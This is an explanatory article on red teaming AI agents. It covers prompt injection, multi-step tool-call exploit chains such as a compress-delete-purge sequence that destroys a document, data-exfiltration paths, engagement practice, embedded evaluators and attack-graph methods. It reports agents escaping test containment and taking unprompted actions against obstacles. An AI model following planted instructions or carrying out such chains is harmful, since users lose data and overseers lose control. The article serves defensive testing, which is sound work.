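# Red teaming AI agents, and whether human testers can foresee multi-step exploits

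## What red teaming an AI agent means and what the open question is

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. It began in military planning, spread to computer security, and since 2023 has become one of the main ways developers and governments examine AI systems. AI agents are a newer target. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as a mail program, a browser or a command line. It can do serious damage through an exploit chain, a sequence of steps that may each look harmless but together cause a harm that no single step causes. Whether human testers can anticipate such chains is an open question, and "anticipate" can mean several things.

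### Agents, vulnerabilities and prompt injection

A language model on its own answers a query in one pass. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, describes an agent as completing a task in a loop: it gathers what it needs, chooses an action, carries it out, reads the result and adjusts. The survey divides this loop into eight stages (perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection), though simple agents skip some of them and most agents repeat others many times. Memory and the interface to the tools persist across turns of the loop, as does the message channel where several agents share the work. Each of these stages and components gives an attacker a way in. Without direct access to the model, an attacker may still be able to write to the agent's memory, publish a page that the agent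 will fetch, or control a tool that it calls.

Official definitions of "vulnerability" cover more than a single faulty part, such as a mistake in a line of code. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, defines the term as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, and lists unexpected interactions between systems among the causes. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes a characteristic of design, location, security posture or operation, "or any combination thereof". Under either definition, a system can be vulnerable even if every part of it works as its makers intended.

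Prompt injection is the best-known weakness of agents. An attacker plants instructions in data the agent will read, such as an email, a file or a web page, and the agent follows them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, traces it to an old problem in computing, the lack of a clear line between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Current agents generally combine the developer's instructions and outside material into a single input, so a stranger's email reaches the model the same way as the task. In simulated offices, CAISI's testers frequently got an agent to run an untrusted program, send a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, and write personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet.

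### From war games to language models

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, an early nineteenth-century Prussian army tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. By the 1960s the US military was formally using the term for groups that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). In the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams on classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired expert "tiger teams" for much the same purpose. NIST's *red team* entry combines the military and computer security uses, describing people authorised to emulate an adversary in order to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. In AI, the term now also covers software that attacks by itself.

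The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought red teaming to wider public attention, and in 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. As the term spread, its meaning narrowed. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) reported from the next year's conference that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for testing a model by prompting it, while most attendees from computer security still took "red-teaming" to mean breaking into networks. The research literature has the same split. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software.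 An agent is a model inside ordinary software, and an attacker will use whichever part is weakest, so a team that tests only the model or only the software does not imitate a real attacker.

### Three requests to an office assistant

Suppose an office assistant works for one employee and has twelve tools: mail reading, mail sending, a calendar, an address book, file reading, file writing, file deletion, file sharing, team chat, a browser, a command line, and a store of notes that lasts between sessions. Someone who has got into the employee's account asks it to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the uncompressed original as a duplicate, and finally to clear out old archives. The assistant complies with all three requests, and the last one deletes the only remaining copy of the document. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this chain as its opening example of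 "sequential tool attack chaining".

Deleting the original would normally be destructive, but it is safe here because the archive exists. Once the original is gone, though, the usually routine task of clearing out archives becomes destructive. The harm therefore depends on the state of the files at the moment of each call. It also depends on order, since clearing out archives at the start would not have removed the new one. Permissions matter too, because an assistant that could move files to a recoverable bin, but could not empty the bin, could carry out all three requests without loss.

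This puts a hard limit on any filter that examines calls one at a time. The text of the clean-up call is the same whether or not the archive holds the last copy of something, so the filter must either block ordinary housekeeping or let the destruction through. To tell the cases apart, it needs access to the session history or the folder's contents.

Li and colleagues built 483 cases of this type, with chains of two to six calls. On average across eight agents, their attacks reached the harmful final call in 91.2% of cases. The attacker had full knowledge of the tools and data, and up to three turns to persuade the agent. Software had already written the earlier steps into the conversation history, so the agent only had to take the last one. The result shows how readily agents finish a chain that appears to be under way, but not whether they would follow the whole chain from the beginning.

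An outsider with no access to the account would have to start from planted text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways into agentic systems, reports that attackers seldom rely on a single flaw. The paths it describes include injections that enter hours or days before the tool call they cause, and pivots in which the abuse of one tool sets up the abuse of another. For example, the office assistant might save text from a web page in its long-term notes, and that text could affect what it emails the following week. A tester who looked only at the later session would see an odd email but not what caused it.

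### What a test of single replies leaves out

Safety tests have mostly given an agent one harmful request and checked that it refuses, Petersen explains in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*, an account of work at the Swiss university EPFL. Researchers there had software split harmful goals into innocuous-looking requests and adapt them as the conversation went on. Across 176 scenarios, this consistently worked better than a single request, and for some models it roughly doubled the rate at which agents completed the harmful task. *AgentLAB* (2026), a set of tests for long attacks, similarly defines its tool-chaining attacks as sequences that the agent would reject if someone asked for them outright. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a red team has to judge the agent's whole trajectory, meaning its full run of actions.

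A second difficulty is that results for a bare model do not carry over to the agent built on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, and found that some attack goals failed entirely against the model alone but succeeded once it ran as an agent. That is a single small model, but results for newer and larger models also vary with their surroundings. In one comparison in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks through tools alone succeeded 66.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's agent framework, while attacks through the prompt alone succeeded 15.9% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 100% and 34.1%. A developer who tested only the prompt would have underestimated how vulnerable these agents were to attacks through tools.

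### Emergent chains, and paths without an attacker

An exploit chain is emergent if testers who examined its parts separately judged each one harmless or unexploitable. Sinha and colleagues give the general principle that individually secure components can interact to form a vulnerable system, and that insecure components can form a secure one with proper controls. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a real case in which CAISI's testers first thought two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers, then exploited them by adding a hijacking attack.

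"Emergent" here describes how a combination relates to its parts, not whether anyone could have predicted the result. The lost document is an emergent harm, but an experienced system administrator might well think of it within a minute. Sinha and colleagues also use "emergence" more loosely, for AI model failures that people do not predict. Defining it that way would make emergent chains unforeseeable and leave nothing to investigate.

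An agent may cause harm without any attacker being involved, by getting round an obstacle because doing so helps with the task its user gave it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is guidance for developers of highly capable agents, which it calls super intelligence agents. It reserves the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. This excludes actions that result from a prompt injection, which count as instructed. The distinction matters for foresight because a tester who imitates an attacker can reason backwards from the harm the attacker wants, but has no hostile goal to reason from when an unprompted path starts with an ordinary task. The agencies advise developers to plan for such paths, and to build their security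 controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

### Foreseeing, finding and excluding

The question of whether humans can foresee emergent exploit chains is too vague to test directly, but it can be split into three testable questions: whether people can write a chain down before anyone tries it, whether they can discover it by testing within a budget, and whether they can design the system so that the whole class of chains cannot occur.

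A fair test of whether people can foresee multi-step exploits would give them the design documents and the list of tools, then collect their predictions before a separate team attacks the running system. Predictions would count only if they named the steps, the permissions required and the resulting harm, because a warning that tools may interact in unexpected ways fits any outcome. The test would also have to limit the number of predictions. Twelve tools already allow 1,728 ordered sequences of three calls, and a list of all of them would include every three-call exploit without showing any foresight. Explanations offered after a discovery are not evidence of foresight, since most chains look obvious once somebody has laid them out. Majumdar and colleagues recommend a roughly similar exercise, in which a red team asks at the design stage how components might interact unexpectedly. They add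 that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem.

Finding an exploit is easier to demonstrate, since one reproducible success proves that a path exists. A failed search proves much less, and its weight depends on the testers' hours, number of attempts and access. In CAISI's experiments on five hijacking tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per task to 80% with 25. Testers also need to check that a success is reproducible. At DEF CON in 2024, participants had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad output, and CSET describes judges working through the weekend to assess the reports by hand. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research suggesting that a large number of successes may be one attack repeated many times, so the number of distinct chains is a better measure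 of what a team has found.

Excluding an outcome does not require listing the chains that could lead to it. Suppose the office assistant's storage keeps a recoverable copy of every file and gives the assistant no way to purge it. Then the three requests above cannot permanently destroy a file, and neither can any other sequence of the assistant's calls, including sequences nobody has imagined. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends controls of this type, such as giving an agent only the access its task needs and, where possible, restricting its network connections to an approved list. The evidence for an exclusion consists of an argument that it holds in every state the system can reach, failed attempts to break it by testers who know the design, and an account of which legitimate tasks the restriction prevents.

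A low attack success rate is not evidence of the same kind. Li and colleagues instructed agents, in a defensive prompt, to weigh harms and benefits before each call. This cut the first-attempt success rate by up to 28.8 percentage points, but the rate stayed at 58.6% or higher, and much of the gain disappeared when the attacker adapted. Training has not ruled out hijacking either. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each.

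Excluding a class of exploits still takes some foresight, though less detailed, because somebody has to define the class correctly. A designer who tried to protect the office assistant's documents by removing its file-deletion tool would have overlooked the file-writing tool, which can overwrite a document, and the command line, which can erase one. The protection has to be built into the storage itself. Even then, it only prevents the loss of files, and a different control would be needed to stop a chain of steps that emails the same document to a stranger.

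## How a red-team engagement is organised

Red teams work in engagements, which are bounded exercises with an agreed target, rules, budget and report. Microsoft and OpenAI have both described theirs at length. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain how OpenAI recruits, equips and briefs outside testers. The advice in both papers rests on experience, because neither company ran two kinds of engagement side by side to see which found more problems.

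### Preparing the test

The team starts by mapping the system. For the office assistant with twelve tools, it would list the account and permissions behind each tool, every place where a stranger's text can enter (mail, shared files, web pages, the long-term notes) and the assets worth protecting, such as client documents. The team needs the design documents and some of the engineers' time, and it produces a diagram of where outside data meets the assistant's powers. A map fails when it leaves out something that matters. In one video-processing product that Microsoft's team tested, the weak point was an outdated media library, ordinary software that a map of only the AI might well have left out. An attacker could have used the library to reach internal resources.

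The threat model sets out who might attack, what they can reach and what harm would follow. Ahmad and colleagues take the practice from software security, citing the industry group OWASP among others, and summarise it as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". Microsoft's version lists the system, the actor, the tactics and techniques, the weakness and the impact. The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user who sets off a failure by accident.

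Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the impact and working backwards, which suits exploit chains. A team that starts from "a client file reaches a stranger" has to work out what must be true just before the last call, and then what must be true before that. If it starts from a catalogue of attack techniques instead, it can test each one separately and never combine them. Threat models also go wrong when the client finalises them too early. OpenAI's staff set the first priorities because they know the earlier test results, but Ahmad and colleagues expect outside testers to add to the list.

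The choice of testers depends on the threat model. Testing an agent requires people who can manipulate a language model and people who can break ordinary software. Some subjects also require specialists to judge the results. Microsoft's team uses language models to judge simple matters such as hate speech, but found them less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity, where it brought in experts. Ahmad and colleagues expect judging to become harder as models grow more capable, because people will need more knowledge to assess the output.

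Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access for testers. A model without safeguards reveals early abilities, but it is awkward to use and behaves unlike the eventual product. A model with some safeguards lets testers test its refusals. A near-final system adds the filters around the model, though it may lack the monitoring and account bans that real users face. The released product is complete, including its connections to outside tools, but by then the public can use it too. This is a problem for agents, because multi-step exploits run through those connections, which may not be complete until release, when there is least time to repair them.

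Written rules set out which systems are off limits, how many hours and model calls the team may use, who can halt the test and who may read the results. Vague rules can lead testers to avoid a system the client wanted tested, or to attack one that belongs to someone else. A separate rule should cover secrecy, because a new way around a safeguard helps attackers if it leaks before the safeguard is fixed. Ahmad and colleagues add that early access gives testers with research or business interests an unfair advantage.

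The last preparation is to build a test environment that contains the damage, with dummy mailboxes, invented documents and a restricted network. Containment can fail, as it did in 2026 when agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An environment can also be too closed, since testers using a mock mail server that delivers nothing cannot find out whether a message from the office assistant would trigger a colleague's assistant.

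### From attack to retest

During the attack, OpenAI lets some testers explore freely and gives others a fixed list of harms to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and that the most effective attacks often combine several weaknesses in the surrounding system. Microsoft's testers use the company's open-source toolkit, PyRIT, to vary attacks and score replies, while people choose the targets and design the larger attacks.

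Whether other people can use a red team's findings depends on what the testers record. OpenAI's testers usually record the prompt and the reply, the type of harm, and a risk rating with reasons. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this format will have to change for systems that call tools. For a multi-step case like the lost document described earlier, the record must also include every tool call and the state of the files at each step.

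A language model can respond differently to the same input, so the team resets the environment, repeats the steps and reports how often they work. In a test of gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times. But if testers wipe an agent's notes after every run, they will miss an exploit chain that plants text in the notes on Monday and takes effect on Friday.

Ranking findings individually can hide multi-step exploits. Teams normally rank findings by the harm they cause and the likelihood that an attacker would succeed in using them. The ability to write a line into an assistant's notes is trivial when scored alone, and so is the assistant's tendency to trust those notes. Together they may form a serious exploit, which a team can miss if it discards low-ranked findings one by one. Keeping all findings in a common list and checking it for combinations before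 the engagement closes takes little effort.

Microsoft's red team identifies risks and leaves the fixes to the product teams, which have the resources to make them. For the outdated media library, the product team installed a secure version and moved the component into an environment without access to network resources. The isolation is more useful against multi-step exploits because it also limits what an attacker could do with the next flaw in the same component, whereas the update fixed only one known flaw.

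OpenAI turns some findings into repeatable tests. For its image generator DALL-E 3, the company used testers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write many more, and checked automatically whether the system refused or rewrote the forbidden ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar test for an agent, based on scenarios from red teaming. ChatGPT Agent ignored irrelevant instructions in its visual browser in 95% of cases, compared with 82% and 89% for two versions of Operator, an earlier browsing agent. It resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and pass it on, compared with 58% for one version of Operator and 75% for the other. These tests covered only the model, not the product's other defences.

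When retesting a repaired system, the team should replay the old attack, try new variants of it, and check that the repair has not introduced other vulnerabilities, a risk that Bullwinkel and colleagues raise. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models. The engagement therefore needs to continue after the team delivers its report.

Guides to red teaming agents mostly add new things to test rather than new stages. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published one in August 2025. According to an online summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, the guide sorts tests into 12 categories, including poisoned memory, abuse of trust between agents, the absence of a required human approver, and whether investigators can reconstruct what an agent did. It suggests measuring how often attacks succeed and how long defenders take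 to notice and contain them. Some of its tests span several steps, such as planting a false result early in a task and checking whether later agents act on it. However, the guide leaves threat modelling to a separate framework, and its four phases (preparation, execution, analysis and reporting) don't include a retest. A team could also test all 12 categories separately without trying an attack that begins in one and ends in another.

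### Four kinds of team

Developers can draw on their own staff, paid outside experts, government institutes and the public. The table gives the typical case for each.

| Team | Access | Skill | Cost | Independence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Deepest, from early versions onwards | Knows the system, may share its designers' assumptions | Permanent salaries | Lowest | Throughout development |
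| Contracted experts | Set by the contract | Chosen for the subject | Paid by the hour or project | Partial, since the client pays and sets the scope | A fixed number of hours |
| Government institute | Can be very deep, by voluntary agreement | AI, computer security and national security together | Public money, plus the developer's engineering time | No commercial stake, but needs the developer's consent | Months, if the relationship lasts |
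| Open competition or bounty | Usually that of an ordinary user | Uneven, with great variety | Prizes, plus the labour of judging | High for entrants, though the organiser picks the targets | A fixed window, sometimes recurring |

Most large developers combine several kinds of testing. The AI company Reflection gives an unusually full breakdown for its Beam model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026). Two contractors, Handshake and Mercor, supplied 1,000 and 500 hours of testing respectively. Reflection itself made more than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours, guided by a list of 19 families of attack. The security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker, and Reflection also used the recurring Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and joined a three-week public bounty.

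The contractors spent 1,500 hours testing 13 kinds of harm, from biological weapons to copyright, or about 115 hours each if they divided the time evenly. Prompt injection was not one of the 13, and Reflection left it mainly to its own automated tests, Gray Swan's attacker and the public contests. The contractors' hours are therefore mostly evidence about what Beam will say or help with, and only slight evidence about how it behaves when a stranger tries to redirect it by email.

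OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent describes human red teaming of two risks, biological misuse and prompt injection. Several cybersecurity organisations tested prompt injection, while an internal team focused on attacks that could extract data. VentureBeat reports that 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 110 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. It also reports 40 hours of testing, but attributes them in one place to the 16 testers and in another to FAR.AI, an outside research group. In a later account of its work with the US and British institutes, OpenAI says its biological safeguards were tested for more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns. None of these figures shows how much time people spent on prompt injection alone.

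### The UK institute's work with OpenAI

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testing concerned users who ask for dangerous help, not hijacking, but it is one of the best-documented examples of a long engagement on an agent. The main account comes from OpenAI, the company under test.

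UK AISI's team included specialists in attacking AI systems and specialists in biosecurity. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models without certain guardrails, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so that the testers could examine one layer at a time, and it stopped the system that bans suspicious accounts.

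UK AISI and OpenAI met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testing started again, sometimes on a configuration that OpenAI had built in response to the latest results. This process produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in policy enforcement, and others to further training of the classifiers that detect misuse. Several faults were in the configuration of the whole product, so testing the model alone would have missed them. VentureBeat reports that there were four rounds and seven "universal" attacks, which could work in any conversation, and that OpenAI patched all seven before the July launch.

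Privileged access saved the testers time, but it makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that real attackers would lack the inside information and could be banned, so they would find some of these failures much harder to reach. Towards the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught an outsider at that stage. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

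AI Lab Watch fairly objects in *ChatGPT Agent* that testers found vulnerabilities and OpenAI fixed them, so it is unclear how hard the next ones are to find. Testers needed more effort to find vulnerabilities as the summer went on, which is good evidence that the system improved. It is weaker evidence of how secure the final version is, because the same people were learning the system while it changed. A cleaner measurement would be to give a new team a fixed budget to attack the finished version and record the hours to its first success.

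### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Later that month, six companies signed a non-binding White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Embedded evaluators may attack a model themselves, but they can also read internal records, question staff and follow decisions during training.

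Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

By mid-October Anthropic had also admitted six people from METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems. They have laptops, office space and the company's everyday internal tools, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without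 permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can ask METR to remove specified material, such as sensitive customer data, and METR may tell readers that it has done so.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether models tried to work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but it cannot ask for them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners but argues that these terms fall short of the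 employee-level access that Altman had promised.

What outside evaluators learn from the access they are formally granted also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to them. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

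The small number of embedded evaluators also limits what they can do. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and compares them unfavourably with the resident examiners at large banks. Embedded evaluators could help find exploit chains because they could look across several product teams at once. But each of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators has a separate subject, so they too could miss a problem that spans more than one.

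### What the scope hides

If the office assistant's owner splits its twelve tools evenly between two red teams, and each team tests only its own six, each can try 216 of the 1,728 ordered sequences of three calls. Neither team can try the other 1,296, three quarters of the total, because they use tools from both sets. For a sequence of *n* calls, the untested share is 1 − 2/2ⁿ, which reaches 97% at six calls. Most sequences are harmless, so this is not the share of exploits missed. If each team takes eight tools and they share four, the untested share for three calls drops from 75% to 44%.

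In practice, the boundary more often falls between professions than between tools. CAISI's chain in ChatGPT Agent combined flaws in ordinary software with a hijacking attack, so a team that worked on only one of these could not have completed it. A test's design can also set a boundary. In its prompt-injection test of Beam, Gray Swan replayed 85 realistic agent sessions from the point where the attacker's text came in, and gave the automated attacker goals that the agent could accomplish in a single turn. The test therefore excluded injections that do their damage over several later turns.

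A test with a narrow scope is easier to repeat, and its result is easier to explain. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that widening the scope from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds more sources of variance at each step. However, a sponsor who publishes a narrow result without stating its scope invites readers to think the test covered every possible risk. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* describes the claim that red teaming can do this as "security theater".

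Separate teams can still test some attacks that cross from one team's area into another's if each team shares a list of what an attacker might be able to do at the boundary. The team that tests the model might report that a stranger can get text into the assistant's notes. The team that tests the file system would then assume the attacker can do this and test what could happen next. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide includes a similar test, in which testers deliberately compromise an agent and measure how far its credentials reach into connected systems. Neither team will test a starting point that the other left off its list.

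## How many multi-step paths a system contains and how they can be mapped

The office assistant has 1,728 possible three-call sequences, and each further call multiplies that number by twelve. A system with *n* possible actions has *n*ᵏ sequences of length *k*, so five calls give 12⁵ = 248,832 sequences and eight calls give 12⁸ = 429,981,696. At one minute per trial, it would take about 173 days without a break to try every five-call sequence once, and more than 800 years to try every eight-call sequence. Neither people nor software can test every path, so testers need to know which steps make other steps possible.

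### Why most sequences do nothing

The figure of 248,832 is too low in one respect because it counts every use of a tool as the same action, even though deleting one file is different from deleting another. If each tool could act on ten different files, people or addresses, the assistant would have 120 possible actions and about 25 billion sequences of five actions.

The count is far too high in another respect, because a call achieves nothing unless its preconditions hold, and in most sequences they don't. Suppose a stranger plants text in something the assistant reads, and a client's document reaches the stranger as a result. Three calls can do this. The first lets the stranger's text in, the second opens the document, and the third sends the contents out. Say the text can come in through mail reading, the calendar or the browser, the assistant can open the document with file reading or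 the command line, and the contents can leave by mail, file sharing, the browser or the command line. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 sequences, or 1.4% of the 1,728. Order matters because an assistant that sends its message before opening the document leaks nothing.

Testers can find these 24 paths by starting from the harm and asking what each step needs, without running 1,728 trials.

### Attack trees and attack graphs

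*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) turns this backward reasoning into a method. The attacker's goal is the root of the tree, and the branches are ways of achieving it. In Schneier's example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open or exploiting a bad installation. OR nodes join alternatives like these, and AND nodes join conditions that must all hold. To overhear the combination, for example, the thief has to be listening and the owner has to say it aloud.

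The analyst gives each leaf a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, the cost of an OR node is that of its cheapest branch, and the cost of an AND node is the sum of its branches. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Paying that person a better salary might raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest attack would then cost only $60,000, because the attacker could use threats instead.

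For the office assistant, the root would be "a stranger has the client's document". An AND node below it would join the three required steps, and an OR node under each step would list the tools that can do it. This tree has 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 leaves, so it is easier to draw and check than 24 separate paths.

It also contains a mistake, because two calls are enough. File sharing can give a stranger access to a document that the assistant has never opened, and one command can open a file and send it. Schneier's procedure offers some protection against such mistakes. The analyst tries to think of every attack on each goal, works down the tree, and then gives the tree to someone else to extend, possibly over several months. Schneier accepts that the analyst may still forget an attack, but the finished tree records what the analyst foresaw, so anyone can later check what it left out.

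An AND node in such a tree shows that several things must happen but not which comes first, and order was essential in the case of the lost document. An attack graph does show the order, because each node is a state of the system and each arrow is an action that changes one state into another. Any path from the starting state to a state where the attacker has reached the goal is an exploit chain.

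Red teams used to draw these graphs by hand. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) describes the results as "gigantic". *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and colleagues, 2002) calls the work "tedious, error-prone, and impractical for attack graphs larger than a hundred nodes". Sheyner and colleagues instead used a model checker, a program that examines a formal model of a system for any way to break a stated rule, such as "an intruder never controls the database server". Model checkers normally report one violation, but they modified theirs to return every path that leads to one.

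*Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprints the full paper, which includes two test networks. The smaller has two servers behind a firewall, an alarm system that monitors traffic between them and the internet, and four kinds of attack step. One of the four is an ordinary remote login, which legitimate users perform all the time. It becomes part of an attack only after an earlier step has made one machine trust another, so it looks harmless on its own. The model describes this network with 91 yes-or-no variables, which allow 2⁹¹ states, or about 2.5 × 10²⁷. Only 101 are reachable, and the program ran in about five seconds.

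The larger network adds two machines, four kinds of attack step, several vulnerabilities and a more flexible firewall. It has 6,190 reachable states, and its attack graph has 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows. The program took two hours to build the graph, although the model checking took five minutes. The network had only five machines, counting the attacker's own, but nobody could reliably draw its attack graph by hand.

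Sheyner and colleagues prove that their graph contains every attack possible in the model, and only states from which the attacker can reach the goal. The proof does not cover vulnerabilities that nobody entered in the model. The method is still useful for emergent chains, because the program can find combinations no one had thought of, provided someone has described the individual steps correctly.

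The graph also shows which steps to block. In the smaller network, three of the four kinds of step were essential, so blocking any one of them would stop the intruder. Without the fourth, a direct break-in from the internet, the intruder could still succeed but would set off the alarm.

### From listing paths to computing what is reachable

Complete graphs soon become too large for computers as well. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) reports that Sheyner's program, when given ten machines with five vulnerabilities each, ran for about 15 minutes and produced ten million arrows. Many of the paths differed only in the order of unrelated steps. An intruder who can break into ten machines independently can do so in 3,628,800 orders, all with the same result.

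Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002), avoid this by assuming that an attacker never loses a privilege once gained, and that no step prevents another. Under this assumption, which they call monotonicity, the analyst can keep a single list of facts, each established or not, instead of tracking whole states. The program begins with the facts that hold at the start. In each round it adds every fact that one available step can establish, and it stops when a round adds nothing new.

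For the office assistant, the mapping starts from the fact that a stranger can send it mail. In the first round, the stranger's text reaches the model. In the second, the model can open the client's document, and the stranger can also obtain the document through the sharing tool. The shortcut missing from the tree therefore appears without anyone looking for it, provided someone has correctly recorded what the sharing tool requires.

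Because the program establishes each fact only once, the work grows as a modest power of the number of facts and steps instead of exponentially. Ammann and colleagues calculate that their method would represent Sheyner's larger network with at most 229 nodes, compared with 5,948. Ou and colleagues quote a 2005 review by Lippmann and Ingols, *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, which found that no system had analysed a network of more than 20 machines. In 2006, Ou and colleagues analysed simulated networks of 1,000 fully connected machines on an ordinary PC.

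However, they had not found an efficient way to list the paths. An earlier version of their software, which printed each attack path separately, ran into an exponential blow-up on a real network of 20 machines. Software can establish with little computation whether an attacker can reach a goal and which facts make that possible, but the number of distinct paths to the goal can be enormous.

Monotonicity does not strictly hold even for ordinary networks. Ammann and colleagues discuss an attack that relays traffic through a machine and uses up one of its network ports, which then seems unavailable for a second attack. They argue that the assumption still does little harm, because a clever attacker could switch the port back and forth between the two attacks. In more than a year of encoding exploits from courses for penetration testers, their laboratory had found none that fit the assumption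 less well. But they leave out the possibility that someone catches the attacker and shuts off access.

The lost document is a harder case. The assistant deletes the original because an archive exists, and the document is lost only when the archive has gone too. A monotonic model never removes a fact, so it would keep "there is no archive", which was true at the start, alongside "there is an archive". It would then report the loss one step too early, straight after the original is deleted. The path would be wrong, but the document can still be lost by the described steps. The simplification generally errs this way. It may report paths that would fail in practice, but it does not miss a harm that the described steps can cause. It is therefore better suited to showing that a harm is impossible than to finding a reproducible exploit.

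### Testing combinations and orders

Drawing an attack graph requires a precise description of every step. Testers who lack these descriptions can use combinatorial testing, which relies on the observation that software failures usually depend on only a few settings.

With *n* factors that each take *v* values, there are *v*ⁿ complete configurations but only C(*n*,*t*) × *v*ᵗ combinations of values for *t* factors at a time, where C(*n*,*t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* factors from *n*. If the assistant's owner can switch each of its twelve tools on or off, there are 2¹² = 4,096 configurations and 220 × 8 = 1,760 combinations of three settings. Each test sets all twelve switches, so it covers 220 of these combinations. Covering all 1,760 would take at least eight tests, and a real test set needs more because some combinations inevitably repeat.

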